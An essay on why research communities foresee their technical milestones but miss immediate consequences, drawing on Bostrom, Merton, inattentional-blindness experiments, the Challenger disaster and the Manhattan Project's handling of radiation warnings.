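# Why technical communities foresee their milestone but miss its immediate consequences

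## The claim and how to test it

Research communities often work for years or decades towards a single technical result. When they reach it, the result changes life outside the field, and people ask whether its makers foresaw the changes. A common answer is that they thought hard about reaching the result and hardly at all about what would happen next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this answer in *Superintelligence* (2014). The pioneers of artificial intelligence (AI) believed that machines would match human intelligence fairly soon, often within about twenty years, but he writes that most of them never considered machines that would surpass it. Their "speculation muscle had so exhausted itself" on the first idea that it "could not grasp the corollary".

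Bostrom's second charge is that the pioneers mostly did not think their work might be dangerous. He finds this astonishing even for a period when few people assessed new technologies critically. He qualifies both charges with "mostly" or "for the most part", and he names an exception, the mathematician I. J. Good, who described the step beyond human intelligence in 1965. So his claim is about most of the community, and whether it is fair depends on what the AI pioneers wrote at the time.

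Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, said the same of technical people in general in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He writes that scientists and technologists, himself included, often fail to understand what their inventions will do while they are in "the rapture of discovery and innovation". He says he knew about the moral dilemmas of weapons research but had not expected to face any in computing, or at least not so soon.

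Joy's testimony is useful, but he does not count cases, and one of his examples fits his account poorly. He suggests that antibiotic-resistant bacteria may be the biggest unintended consequence so far, and he treats them as a surprise. But Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, when the drug had only just reached the public. So whatever went wrong, it was not that nobody had thought of the risk.

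### Milestones and immediate consequences

To test the claim, we define a *milestone* as the technical result a community is working towards, such as a chain reaction, a working network or human-level AI. An *immediate consequence* is an effect that follows within about a decade of reaching the milestone, without a further breakthrough of the same size.

*Locked into the car* (Australian Council of Learned Academies, 2018) lists freedom, accidents, congestion, sedentary habits and land given over to roads as consequences of the car. Some of these needed very little. An accident requires only a car and something in its way. Car suburbs required much more, because manufacturers had to make cars cheap enough for ordinary families, governments had to build roads, and developers had to build houses, all over decades. It seems fair to ask whether an engineer in 1890 had thought about accidents,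 but a bit unreasonable to ask him the same about suburbs.

The suburb was still foreseeable. According to Viewpoint Vancouver (2010), a site about cities, H. G. Wells predicted in 1901 that cars would have their own highways and that southern England would become one vast dormitory for London. Other writers thought such effects nearly impossible to foresee, and O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, traces several of their remarks. Two of them were science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. Asimov held in 1953 that predicting the car in 1880 was easy but predicting a traffic problem was very hard. (He probably overstated the difficulty, since horse-drawn traffic already clogged London in 1880.) Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of nobody who had foreseen what the car would do to American courtship. So a consequence isn't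 necessarily harder to foresee because it is further off. The reason for sticking to immediate consequences has more to do with responsibility, because the people who reach a milestone have some say over what follows directly and much less over what others build on it thirty years later.

The line is harder to draw for human-level AI. Bostrom quotes Good's argument that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. If this is right, the later steps need no further human breakthrough. But Good starts from a machine that is already well ahead of people, and a machine that merely equals them has to get to that point first. Bostrom thinks it would do so quickly. The AI experts in the surveys he reports were less sure. Their combined estimates were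 a 10% chance of superintelligence (a machine far better than people in almost every field) within two years of human-level AI, and a 75% chance within thirty. The estimates don't settle whether the step would come within a decade, and Bostrom warns that the samples were small and possibly unrepresentative.

Readers of the book argued over the same point in the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*. One participant asked why builders could not stop at the human level by fixing a machine's program in its hardware and cutting it off from networks. Another replied that anyone who can build such a machine probably knows enough to keep going. The group's notes also point out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first machine to qualify will already be far better than people at many of them. Part of the consequence will then have arrived with the milestone.

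### Merton's five sources

The sociologist Robert K. Merton asked in 1936 why people fail to anticipate the results of what they do. His paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, is still the usual starting point. He listed five sources of unanticipated results and noted that such results need not be bad.

The first cause is ignorance. The knowledge may not exist, or may take more effort to get than it seems to be worth. Someone who plants an unlabelled seedling by the back door may not know that its roots will be in the drains fifteen years later. The second cause is error, where the person has the facts but reasons badly from them, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. A cook makes this mistake by doubling the baking time when doubling a cake recipe.

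Merton called his next source the "imperious immediacy of interest": people want the intended result so much that they ignore the other results. For example, a student stays up all night to finish an essay and sleeps through the next morning's exam. The student knows the effects of a night without sleep but ignores them because the essay is due. Of the five sources, this one is closest to what Bostrom and Joy describe.

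Basic values can have a similar effect when people act because they think the act is right in itself, and so do not ask what will come of it. For example, someone who believes that friends owe each other the truth tells a friend that his novel is bad, and loses the friend. Joy's essay has some of this too, since he writes of science's overriding desire to know, which sounds more like a value than like excitement. In practice it may be hard to tell a researcher who is too absorbed to think about consequences from one who believes that knowledge is always worth having.

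The remaining source is a prediction that changes what it predicts. For example, a radio station warns of a jam on the motorway, drivers take the back roads, and the motorway stays clear. The forecast was good but failed because people believed it. This complicates checking old warnings against later events, because a warning that worked can look exactly like a false alarm.

Merton also observed that people later revise their stated intentions to fit what happened, like the rider who falls off a horse and says he was only dismounting. Memories of what people foresaw have the same problem, so letters and minutes from the time are better evidence than memoirs.

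### What "missed" can mean

Merton's list explains why a consequence goes unanticipated, so it is less useful when somebody did anticipate the consequence and it happened anyway. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024), Andrews distinguishes unintended consequences from unanticipated ones. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness does not intend the drowsiness but expects it, and so tells the patient not to drive. Andrews also points out that people tend to treat a failure to anticipate harm as a moral lapse, when it could equally come from a lack of competence or bad incentives.

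Suppose a town builds a bypass and the shops on the old main road close. The council says it never saw this coming. Several quite different things may have happened:

- Nobody on the council, or anywhere else, gave the shops a thought.
- A shopkeeper worked it out and wrote to the council, and a clerk filed the letter.
- The councillors read the letter and built the road regardless, perhaps because they thought the shopkeeper was exaggerating, or perhaps because the government had already signed the contract.
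- Nobody could have known, because the shops went under only when a supermarket chain that did not yet exist opened beside the new road.

In each of these the shops are shut and the council is surprised, or says it is. To find out which one happened, one has to put four questions to the record:

1. Was the consequence stated in time?
2. Did the statement reach those who decided?
3. Could they have acted?
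4. Did the consequence occur as described?

"In time" means early enough that a different decision was still open. A statement by an outsider, such as Wells, who did not make cars, is some evidence that people could have known, but it does not show that the technical community did know. A record with no warning is harder to interpret, because it fits equally well with a council that never thought about the shops and one that could not have known. We can distinguish these cases by asking whether the facts that imply the consequence were already available. If the council had a traffic survey showing that most of the shops' customers were passing drivers, it could have worked out the consequence.

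A reply to a warning, or the minutes of a meeting where people discussed it, is good evidence that the warning reached those who made the decision. Publication alone doesn't show that they read it. It is also necessary to identify who made the decision, since in a large project it may have been neither the scientists nor their managers.

The decision-makers could have acted only if they had a tolerable alternative that would have changed the outcome. A lab that stops work while its rivals carry on may change very little. The law can also limit what people can do. Andrews describes how American courts usually want evidence of harm before they grant relief, and how an issue generally needs press coverage and organised advocates before legislators take it up. Under those conditions, a consequence can be common knowledge for years while nobody has the means to prevent it. But being unable to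 act is also a very convenient excuse, so the claim needs evidence that the decision-makers looked for alternatives and found none.

The last question is needed because people make many predictions and remember the accurate ones. In 1964, Asimov published forecasts for 2014. Scientific American later checked them and found that some were right, but that the moon colonies had not been built and the desert solar stations had come late. Quoting only the correct forecasts can make him seem unusually farsighted. Similarly, quoting the one warning that came true and omitting the many others can make a community seem to have ignored good advice.

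Scoring a forecast also takes some judgement. The Federal Highway Administration, the American government's road agency, reviewed what leading people of the 1890s had predicted about transport and concluded that none had even remotely foreseen the future of the car. That would be a failure to foresee the milestone rather than its consequences. But the agency's own list includes the forecast that electric carriages would replace horses, which sounds a lot like foreseeing the car. A fair test has to settle in advance what a forecast must get right, including the kind of effect and roughly how and when it would come about.

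### Four explanations

There are four main explanations of why communities seem to miss the immediate consequences of their milestones. The first is that pursuing a goal narrows attention, so people absorbed in reaching the milestone do not think about what follows it. The second is that someone in the organisation foresaw the consequences, but the people in charge never heard the warning or did not believe it. The third is that people foresaw the consequences but could not act. The fourth is that nobody could have foreseen them, and the pattern comes from hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once one knows it.

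Each explanation implies different answers to the four questions. If narrowed attention was the cause, the insiders should have had the facts but drawn no conclusion from them. The case would be greatly strengthened if someone with the same facts and less at stake did draw it. If the organisation was at fault, the records should contain a timely warning, and there should have been a decision-maker who could have used it. If people were unable to act, they should have received and believed the warning but had no alternatives left. If nobody could have known, there should be no accurate forecasts, or only a few lucky ones among many that were wrong.

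The explanations can overlap. A councillor who has spent ten years getting a bypass built will probably give too little weight to a letter against it, and in that case narrowed attention is why the council discounts the warning. But the explanations call for different remedies. Asking the council to imagine what might go wrong could help if nobody had thought of the effect on shops, but it would do little if the council had already read the letter.

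## The view that pursuing a goal narrows attention

The best-known phrase for this view comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs. In April 1954, while defending his security clearance at a government hearing, he said, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). *Technical sweetness* is the appeal of a problem whose solution fits together well, and the worry is that it draws attention away from what the solution will do.

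People often take the remark to be about the atomic bomb, but he was explaining his change of mind about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. In 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientific advisers that opposed a crash programme to build one, partly because it would kill so many civilians. Nobody had a workable design at that point. By 1951 there was one, and he told the hearing that the programme had become "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". (He did say that the atomic bomb had gone the same way, with people debating what to do with it only after they had made it.)

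So Oppenheimer already knew about the consequence he was describing. His committee had put it in writing two years before the sweet design appeared. The design made him stop objecting, which sounds more like Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" than like blindness. He also had a motive for telling the story this way. He was accused of having lacked enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, and would naturally want to say that a good design had won him over. In June 1954 the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists reported on scientists' statements about his case, most of which discussed that charge.

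In *The Bitter Aftertaste of “Technical Sweetness”*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues that scientists absorbed in a technically sweet problem can miss what "might be obvious to those with a bit more distance". Her example is Victor Frankenstein, who cuts himself off from friends and family to finish his creature and doubts the project only when the creature wakes. She sees a similar pattern at Los Alamos. Most of the scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944, reports from captured territory showed that Germany had not even built a working reactor, and one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned. The others carried on, and Oppenheimer later recalled that they never worked harder than in the summer of 1945. After the first test explosion, known as Trinity, the physicist Victor Weisskopf wrote that they felt elated, then realised they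 were tired, "and then we were worried".

This view predicts that worry will arrive only after success. But Douglas's account contains other causes. The war with Japan was still going on, and the laboratory forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, which is closer to the organisational explanation. She also reports that many of the scientists had come to believe that using the bomb would show people how destructive it was and so end war. They may have been wrong, but they had given some thought to the consequences.

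"Narrowed attention" can mean several things. People busy with a demanding task may fail to notice something irrelevant to it. They may ask only the questions their goal requires. Or they may doubt they will succeed, and so make no plans for what happens if they do. The evidence for each is quite different.

### Failing to notice

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to see a visible but unexpected thing while concentrating on something else. In the famous demonstration, *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 228 people, nearly all students, a 75-second video in which a team in white and a team in black each passed a basketball around. Each viewer counted one team's passes, and half had the harder task of counting bounced and thrown passes separately. Around 45 seconds in, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players,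 staying in view for five seconds. Of the 192 viewers whose data the researchers kept, 46% did not notice the woman or the gorilla. The harder task reduced the share who did notice from 64% to 45%.

The gorilla was black, and 58% of people following the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those following the white team. People seem to spot an unexpected thing more easily when it resembles what they are already looking at. If thinking works in a similar way, a physicist will notice an unexpected physical effect more easily than a political one. The scientists at Los Alamos loosely fit this pattern, since they made contingency plans for the Trinity test and knew that the explosion might kill many people on the site.

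Experts miss things too. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training also missed it. Hults, Ding and colleagues review this and similar experiments in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), and report that standard measures of cognitive ability hardly predict who will notice an unexpected object. So being exceptionally clever wouldn't have helped the people at Los Alamos much.

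Knowing about the effect doesn't help much. According to the Illinois News Bureau, Simons showed a new version of the video to an audience of vision scientists. Most of them knew about the gorilla, and most still missed at least one of two other unexpected events.

These experiments differ greatly from work in a research field. The gorilla was on screen for five seconds, while the physicists had years to think. The gorilla was also in plain view, whereas the physicists had to work out that a chain reaction could lead to an arms race. "Blindness" may be too strong a word even for the laboratory result. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) reports newer work that finds some awareness in people who say they saw nothing. The experiments show that people who concentrate on a task notice less of everything else, especially when the task is hard, but they don't show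 that this effect lasts for years.

### Asking only what the goal requires

The idea that goals limit which questions people ask has better support. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) replaced the gorilla with a breast mass, which radiologists ought to care about. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules on a series of chest scans, the last of which also contained a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. Sixty-six percent of them did not report it, even when the researchers asked directly afterwards whether the scan had shown signs of breast cancer. When 30 other radiologists viewed the same scan with a list of possible findings to tick, including a breast mass, only one missed it.

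Neither years of experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss the mass in the first group. Hults and colleagues point out that the scan also showed swollen lymph nodes, and that noticing one problem might lead people to look for others, so the 66% may not be the true rate for a wholly unexpected finding. But that matters little here. Both groups had the training to recognise a breast mass, and what differed most was the question. (The second group also worked online and saw two cases instead of seven, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

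This is probably the closest experimental match to what Bostrom and Joy describe, in which people have the knowledge they need but never apply it. It also suggests that the problem is hard to fix. The second group did well because somebody had put "breast mass" on the list. Telling a field to think broadly doesn't give it a list of consequences to check for, and someone can only write that list if they have already thought of the consequences.

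*A hypothesis is a liability* (Yanai and Lercher, 2020) describes a similar experiment in data analysis. Students received an invented dataset of 1,786 people's daily steps and body mass index, which formed a picture of a waving gorilla when plotted against each other. Some students were given three specific hypotheses to test and were also invited to report anything else they could conclude. Others were simply asked what they concluded. The odds of finding the gorilla were nearly five times higher in the group without hypotheses. There were only 33 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the open invitation did little for the group with hypotheses. Many of them never plotted the data, because testing their three hypotheses didn't require it.

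In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object to all experiments of this kind. They argue that people always look with some question in mind, and that there is always an indefinite number of things they are not looking for. A meteorologist who misses a cloud shaped like a gorilla, for example, has not failed at meteorology. An earlier essay, *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, adds that viewers told to look for the gorilla would presumably miscount the passes. On this account, the experimenters choose what counts as obvious, then express surprise when people who were doing something else don't see it.

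I find no easy way around the point about obviousness, and it should make us more careful with the historical cases.

It is easy to say which question a field should have asked once the consequence has happened, but this objection bears more on whether the field is to blame than on how its attention narrowed. Felin and colleagues agree that what people see depends on what they are asking, and this part of the view rests only on that claim. The comparison with the cloud also works less well for a radiologist who misses a tumour, because the tumour matters by the standards of radiology.

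### Doubting success

People may also fail to plan because they don't expect to succeed. Suppose a community gives its milestone a 10% chance, and thinks that a certain consequence is 90% likely if the milestone arrives. Suppose too that nothing else could bring the consequence about. Then its chance today is

0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, or 9%.

When the milestone is reached, its probability becomes 1 and the probability of the consequence jumps to 90%. Nobody has learned anything new about the consequence, because it was always 90% likely given the milestone, and anyone in the field could have said so.

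Suppose the consequence would do 100 units of damage, and preparing for it costs 20 units and prevents all of the damage. Today the expected damage is 9 units, so preparing looks wasteful. On the day the milestone is reached, the expected damage is 90 units, and preparing is clearly worthwhile. A sensible planner would start once the expected damage passed 20 units, which happens when the milestone's chance reaches about 22%. Planning can therefore lag even when nobody has overlooked the consequence.

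This excuse fails if the damage is large enough. At 1,000 units of damage, the expected loss today would already be 90, and the planner should start at once. The excuse also fails if there will be no time to prepare later. And some preparation, such as writing a memo about what would follow, might take effort equivalent to only one unit, which is worthwhile at a 9% probability if the memo has a reasonable chance of helping. So doubt can explain why a community built no defences, but it is a poor explanation for why nobody spent even an afternoon considering what would follow.

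There is some evidence that technical communities doubt their own success. Most physicists in 1939 thought a bomb was remote, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic rules, has recalled that getting the network to work at all was hard enough. Even at Trinity, Douglas reports, the scientists ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion, and most guessed far too low. Oppenheimer guessed the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, and the true figure was nearer 20,000. The bets may not have reflected sincere beliefs, but the scientists were clearly not taking a big success for granted. Doubt cannot excuse Bostrom's AI pioneers, however, if they really expected human-level machines within about twenty years.

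People may also picture distant or unlikely events more vaguely, which would make planning worse. Psychologists call this idea *construal level theory*. In a 1998 experiment, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked 32 people to imagine everyday activities either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, and the difference was large, at 0.92 standard deviations. A field thinking about a far-off milestone might similarly focus on its purpose and skip the details.

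The effect has mostly disappeared in larger tests. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues ran four experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The difference between tomorrow and next year shrank to 0.08 standard deviations, about a third of an answer out of 19. To test likelihood, they asked people to imagine helping a friend move house when the friend had either a 5% or a 95% chance of needing the help. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. In a separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies, and 19 failed to replicate.

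*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary by defenders of the theory, attributes the result of Calderon and colleagues to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions. It also reports a new study that does find an effect of time, so the effect may be real. But the argument that doubt causes poor planning is better based on the arithmetic, which doesn't assume that people imagine unlikely events differently from likely ones.

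### From one person to a whole field

All of these experiments tested people one at a time, and one person's narrow attention does not explain why a whole community missed something. A field contains theorists and engineers, people who badly want to reach the milestone and people who work mainly for the salary. Even if each of them has a narrow view, they may be attending to different things. Suppose 50 radiologists each have a five-in-six chance of missing the gorilla, as in the 2013 experiment, and their misses are independent. The chance that all 50 miss it is about one in 9,000.

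A natural reply is that the misses are not independent, because training and shared excitement direct everyone's attention to the same things. The basketball experiment gives some idea of how much this could matter. In one version of the video, Simons and Chabris filmed the teams and the gorilla separately and overlaid the footage, so that everyone looked slightly transparent. Only 2 of the 24 people counting the white team's passes noticed the gorilla, compared with 11 of the 24 counting the black team's. A group in which everyone counted the white team's passes would therefore be much worse at noticing the gorilla than a group split between the two teams.

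The evidence that professional training has this effect is less clear. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a 2023 study of fingerprint examiners, experts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did. But Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Perhaps training sharpens attention to what people learn to look for in their work, such as guns for police officers, and dulls it to everything else, such as the gorilla, but two studies are limited evidence for this.

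People also choose their field, and those with doubts can leave it. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, average support for finishing the bomb rose slightly among the people who remained. Excitement could have the same effect more gradually, by attracting people who share it and making the others feel like a nuisance.

Even when everyone in a community pursues the same goal, narrowed attention does not fully explain why they would all miss a consequence. If 50 people all count white passes, and each has only the 2-in-24 chance of seeing the gorilla, the chance that nobody sees it is still only about 1%. In a field of hundreds, a consequence would go unnoticed only for a stronger reason, such as nobody in the field having the knowledge to work it out. Otherwise somebody will probably notice, and the view has to explain why the others did not listen.

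## The view that organisations lose or discount warnings

An organisation can lose or discount a warning simply because of how it divides its work and what it rewards, even if nobody in it is wicked or stupid.

### How warnings get lost

*Compartmentalisation* means dividing a project so that each person knows only what their own task requires. It is usually a security measure, since a spy in one department can steal only that department's secrets. But it can also keep anyone from reaching a conclusion that depends on facts held by different teams. Suppose one team at a drug company knows that a new pill slightly raises blood pressure, and another knows that most of the buyers will have weak hearts. Neither team knows enough to see the danger, so it goes unreported even though nobody has suppressed a warning.

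Even when somebody does write one, it has to travel upwards. Managers summarise what they hear before passing it on, and leave out whatever seems minor. The American atomic bomb project had a long chain of this kind. A scientist who knew of a danger would tell Oppenheimer, and Oppenheimer would tell General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the whole project. Groves would tell Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and Stimson would tell President Harry Truman. That makes four handovers. If each person passes a warning on half the time, and their choices are independent, the chance that it reaches Truman is

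0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

Fairly conscientious managers also lose many warnings. If each passes on 90% of the warnings they receive, about a third still disappear. Repetition helps, but slowly. At the original 50% rate, it would take 11 separate warnings for a better than even chance that at least one got through.

The real odds could be worse or better than this. Choices are rarely independent, and a general who thinks a subject unimportant will probably drop the eleventh warning for the same reason he dropped the first. Managers may also behave differently in a taller hierarchy. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, point out that theories conflict on this, and that information economists expect middle managers to pass more suggestions upward as the number of levels grows. The calculation therefore shows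 how losses compound, but doesn't estimate the odds for any real organisation.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organisation's ordinary structure keeps people from knowing what happens in other parts of it. Distance, specialist language, short summaries and too much reading all contribute. Her main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had failed in cold weather. Vaughan found from NASA's records that managers had followed the safety rules, contrary to the usual account that they broke them to keep to their schedule.

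The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers relied on briefings from the engineers who worked on each part and could challenge only what those engineers presented. On the night before Challenger's launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold weather on a conference call. The booster contractor's engineers advised against launching. The contractor's staff then left the call to confer, the managers overruled the engineers, and the company came back and recommended launching. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected.

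Vaughan's account makes this a less clear case of a lost warning than it looks, because NASA had the facts from which someone could have worked out the warning, but not quite the warning itself. The engineers had seen damage to the boosters on earlier flights, found a cause each time, and come to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. All but one of them expected more damage that night but not a disaster, and the one who feared a disaster said nothing during the call. Afterwards two investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with damage across all the launches and found a clear link. Everyone had had access to the data, but nobody had made the chart, much like the students who missed the gorilla because they never plotted their data.

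Sometimes the facts are missing as well, because looking for them is nobody's job. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) describe research that nobody funds or finishes, although people outside the research system often think it worth doing. Suppose a council measures traffic speed on its new bypass, because it has to report the figure to the government, but never measures the noise. A resident who complains about the noise has no numbers to offer, and the council can truthfully say that it has no evidence of a problem. Frickel and colleagues call this the "systematic nonproduction of knowledge". It is systematic because the people who set research agendas have reasons to pay for some answers and not others.

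Rewards for being first make organisations more likely to discount warnings, since anyone who stops to check may lose to someone who doesn't. Physicists felt this pressure in the race to publish on fission in 1939. NASA had no rival of that kind, but it had promised Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites, so more flights meant more income. Vaughan argues that the pressure to fly shaped what both engineers and managers considered reasonable, and she doesn't think anyone knowingly traded lives for money. Stopping flights for months to test a problem they had already judged acceptable would have seemed excessive to them.

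An organisation is also slower to act when the harm falls on outsiders. If a factory's fumes make its own workers ill, the manager hears about it within the week, but people made ill in the next village may not know the cause, and they don't attend the factory's meetings. Much the same issue arises with internal research at Meta, Facebook's owner, into harm to its users.

### Radiation and the atomic bomb

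All of these mechanisms were at work in the atomic bomb project. The historian Sean Malloy used documents from the time to establish what Americans knew about the bomb's radiation before they dropped it on Hiroshima (*A Very Pleasant Way to Die*, 2012). An atomic explosion releases neutrons and gamma rays within the first minute. It also creates radioactive debris, later called *fallout*, which can drift for miles before it settles. The neutrons and gamma rays did most of the radiation harm in Japan. People who had seemed to be recovering from slight injuries lost their hair, bled internally and died weeks later.

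Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had described much of this in March 1940. They told the British government that wind could carry radioactive material and kill people several miles away. People near the edge of the danger zone might suffer delayed effects, they wrote, and would have no warning until it was too late. They suggested that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would probably kill large numbers of civilians. In November 1941 an American scientific committee reported that the radioactivity might affect living things as much as the explosion.

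Knowledge of the medical effects improved quickly after that. In 1942 the University of Chicago laboratory that was building the first nuclear reactor set up a Health Division under the radiologist Robert Stone to protect the project's workers. The division tested radiation on animals and on some people. By 1944 project doctors knew that radiation sickness and changes in the blood appeared in people at doses between 20 and 100 roentgens (a unit of exposure). They had also seen fatal bleeding and tumours in animals. Malloy concludes that they had documented most of the serious injuries that Japanese doctors would later encounter.

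Groves and his advisers had also discussed using radiation itself as a weapon. In 1943 a committee studied whether either side might scatter radioactive material over its enemy. Members of the project compared this with poison gas, which President Roosevelt had repeatedly said the United States would not use first. Groves wrote that he did not believe the country would start such warfare. There is no evidence that anyone told Roosevelt or Stimson about the research.

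The physicists building the bomb at Los Alamos knew something about radiation. New arrivals in April 1943 heard in their introductory lectures that the bomb would give off dangerous neutrons. But Groves's compartmentalisation rules kept them from learning most of what the Health Division had found, and the Health Division knew very little about the bomb. Groves later admitted that he wanted compartmentalisation partly so that scientists would "stick to their knitting". Many physicists still believed that the body could fully recover from radiation damage, although the Health Division had good evidence against this. Victor Weisskopf recalled in a memoir that people at Los Alamos had discussed radiation sickness constantly, but Malloy found no documents from the time to support him.

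Blast was also much easier to talk about than radiation. In December 1941 the chemist George Kistiakowsky wrote a study of what uranium bombs would destroy. He considered only the explosion, because the lethal action of the radioactive materials had "no counterpart in ordinary bombs". Military planners had years of data on blast and shared codes for the damage it did to buildings, but nobody had a simple way to tell a general what a given dose of radiation would do to a city.

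A few people at Los Alamos raised the subject of radiation. Joseph Hirschfelder, a theoretical physicist, wrote to Oppenheimer in April 1945 that the bomb could be used in a way that added radiation damage to the blast, and there is no record of a reply. In June he and a colleague, John Magee, warned that fallout from the Trinity test might force nearby towns to evacuate. James Nolan, a doctor at the laboratory, recalled years later that when he took a safety plan to Groves, Groves asked, "are you a Hearst propagandist?", referring to a newspaper chain known for sensational stories (National Security Archive, 2024).

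Groves did approve radiation monitoring and an evacuation plan, largely because he wanted to avoid lawsuits. The planners still overlooked the Ratliffs, a couple who lived near the test site with their grandson. Louis Hempelmann, who ran the laboratory's health group, later calculated that they had received 47 roentgens in two weeks, when the allowable limit was 1.4. He and his colleagues visited the family several times but apparently never told them their health might be at risk. Hempelmann said long afterwards that some people had probably received too much radiation, but that nobody could prove it, so "we just assumed we got away with it."

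The people choosing Japanese targets heard even less about radiation. In May 1945 Oppenheimer gave the target committee a short memo estimating that radiation would kill within about six-tenths of a mile and injure within a mile. His recommendations concerned only the safety of American air crews and of troops who might enter the city later. On 31 May he told the more senior Interim Committee that neutrons would be dangerous to life for at least two-thirds of a mile. That committee's records contain no other mention of the bomb's radiation, and Stimson, its chairman, left the subject out when he reported to Truman on 6 June.

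The warning did reach Stimson, but in a form that gave him little reason to pass it on. There is no sign that Oppenheimer told the committee that people would go on dying for weeks. Without that detail, a danger within two-thirds of a mile sounds trivial next to an explosion that would flatten most of the same area. The physicist Norman Ramsey later said that the planners assumed anyone with radiation damage "would have been killed with a brick first". People can evidently pass on the facts without conveying why they matter, and the 6% calculation doesn't account for this.

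After Trinity, Oppenheimer recommended exploding the bomb at 1,850 feet because that height was right for "the maximum demolition of light structures", such as wooden houses. It also kept most of the radioactive material off the ground, but that was luck. Oppenheimer more or less admitted this in September 1945, when he said that he didn't know what they would have done if a bigger blast had required more contamination. Groves claimed after the war that the project had set the height to limit radiation, but Malloy finds no evidence for this.

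The clearest example of filtering concerns American soldiers. The army was running out of undamaged cities to bomb, and planners considered using the weapon on Japanese troops during an invasion. On 25 July Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, wrote to Groves about how American forces could then advance through the area. He said they would need a strong, steady wind blowing towards the enemy, and ideally rain. They should wait in armoured vehicles about ten miles away, then pass quickly along the edges of the devastated area, wearing masks against the dust and with monitoring vehicles ahead of them. He attached a table of the effects of different doses on people.

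Five days later Groves wrote to General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff. He expected no damaging effects on the ground from radioactive materials, and thought that troops could move through immediately, "preferably by motor but on foot if desired". He left out the earlier memo's table and almost all of its conditions. Both memos survive, so we can see exactly what Groves removed when he passed the information on.

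The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and reports of delayed deaths soon followed. On 24 August two Health Division scientists at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, concluded that the Japanese reports were mostly trustworthy. They had seen no victims and relied on what the project knew before Hiroshima. The next morning Groves telephoned Oak Ridge, but he spoke to Charles Rea, a hospital surgeon with no expertise in radiation. Rea told him that the deaths were probably from ordinary burns and that the reports were propaganda. According to the transcript, Atomic Archive's *Memorandum of Telephone conversations between General Groves and Lt. Col. Rea* (1945), he also advised Groves to "get some big-wig to put a counter-statement in the paper".

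Groves had nonetheless sent his own teams to Japan, and they confirmed that radiation had killed people. Wellerstein (2012), in *Who knew about radiation sickness, and when?*, cites later estimates that deaths from acute radiation exposure made up about 15–20% of total casualties. Frisch and Peierls had therefore been right about delayed deaths, but fallout, which had worried them most, mattered much less at Hiroshima than the initial burst of radiation.

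### Whether Truman would have acted differently

Malloy finds it hard to imagine Truman giving up the bomb, given the cost of the project and the continuing war in the Pacific. But he thinks a briefing on radiation might well have changed how Truman used it. Officials were still discussing targets, and whether to warn Japan or demonstrate the weapon first. Marshall had argued in May for hitting a strictly military target. The comparison with poison gas had already made Groves and others wary in 1943, and Groves was plainly alarmed when newspapers began reporting on radiation. Malloy infers that they suspected their superiors would be troubled by a weapon that went on killing after the battle.

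Alex Wellerstein, also a historian, accepts nearly all of Malloy's account but doubts this part. He writes that "you don't call off a massacre" because it might kill a few more people than you intended. He adds that the scientists could not have given a plausible figure beforehand, and that officials would probably have dismissed 15–20% as too high.

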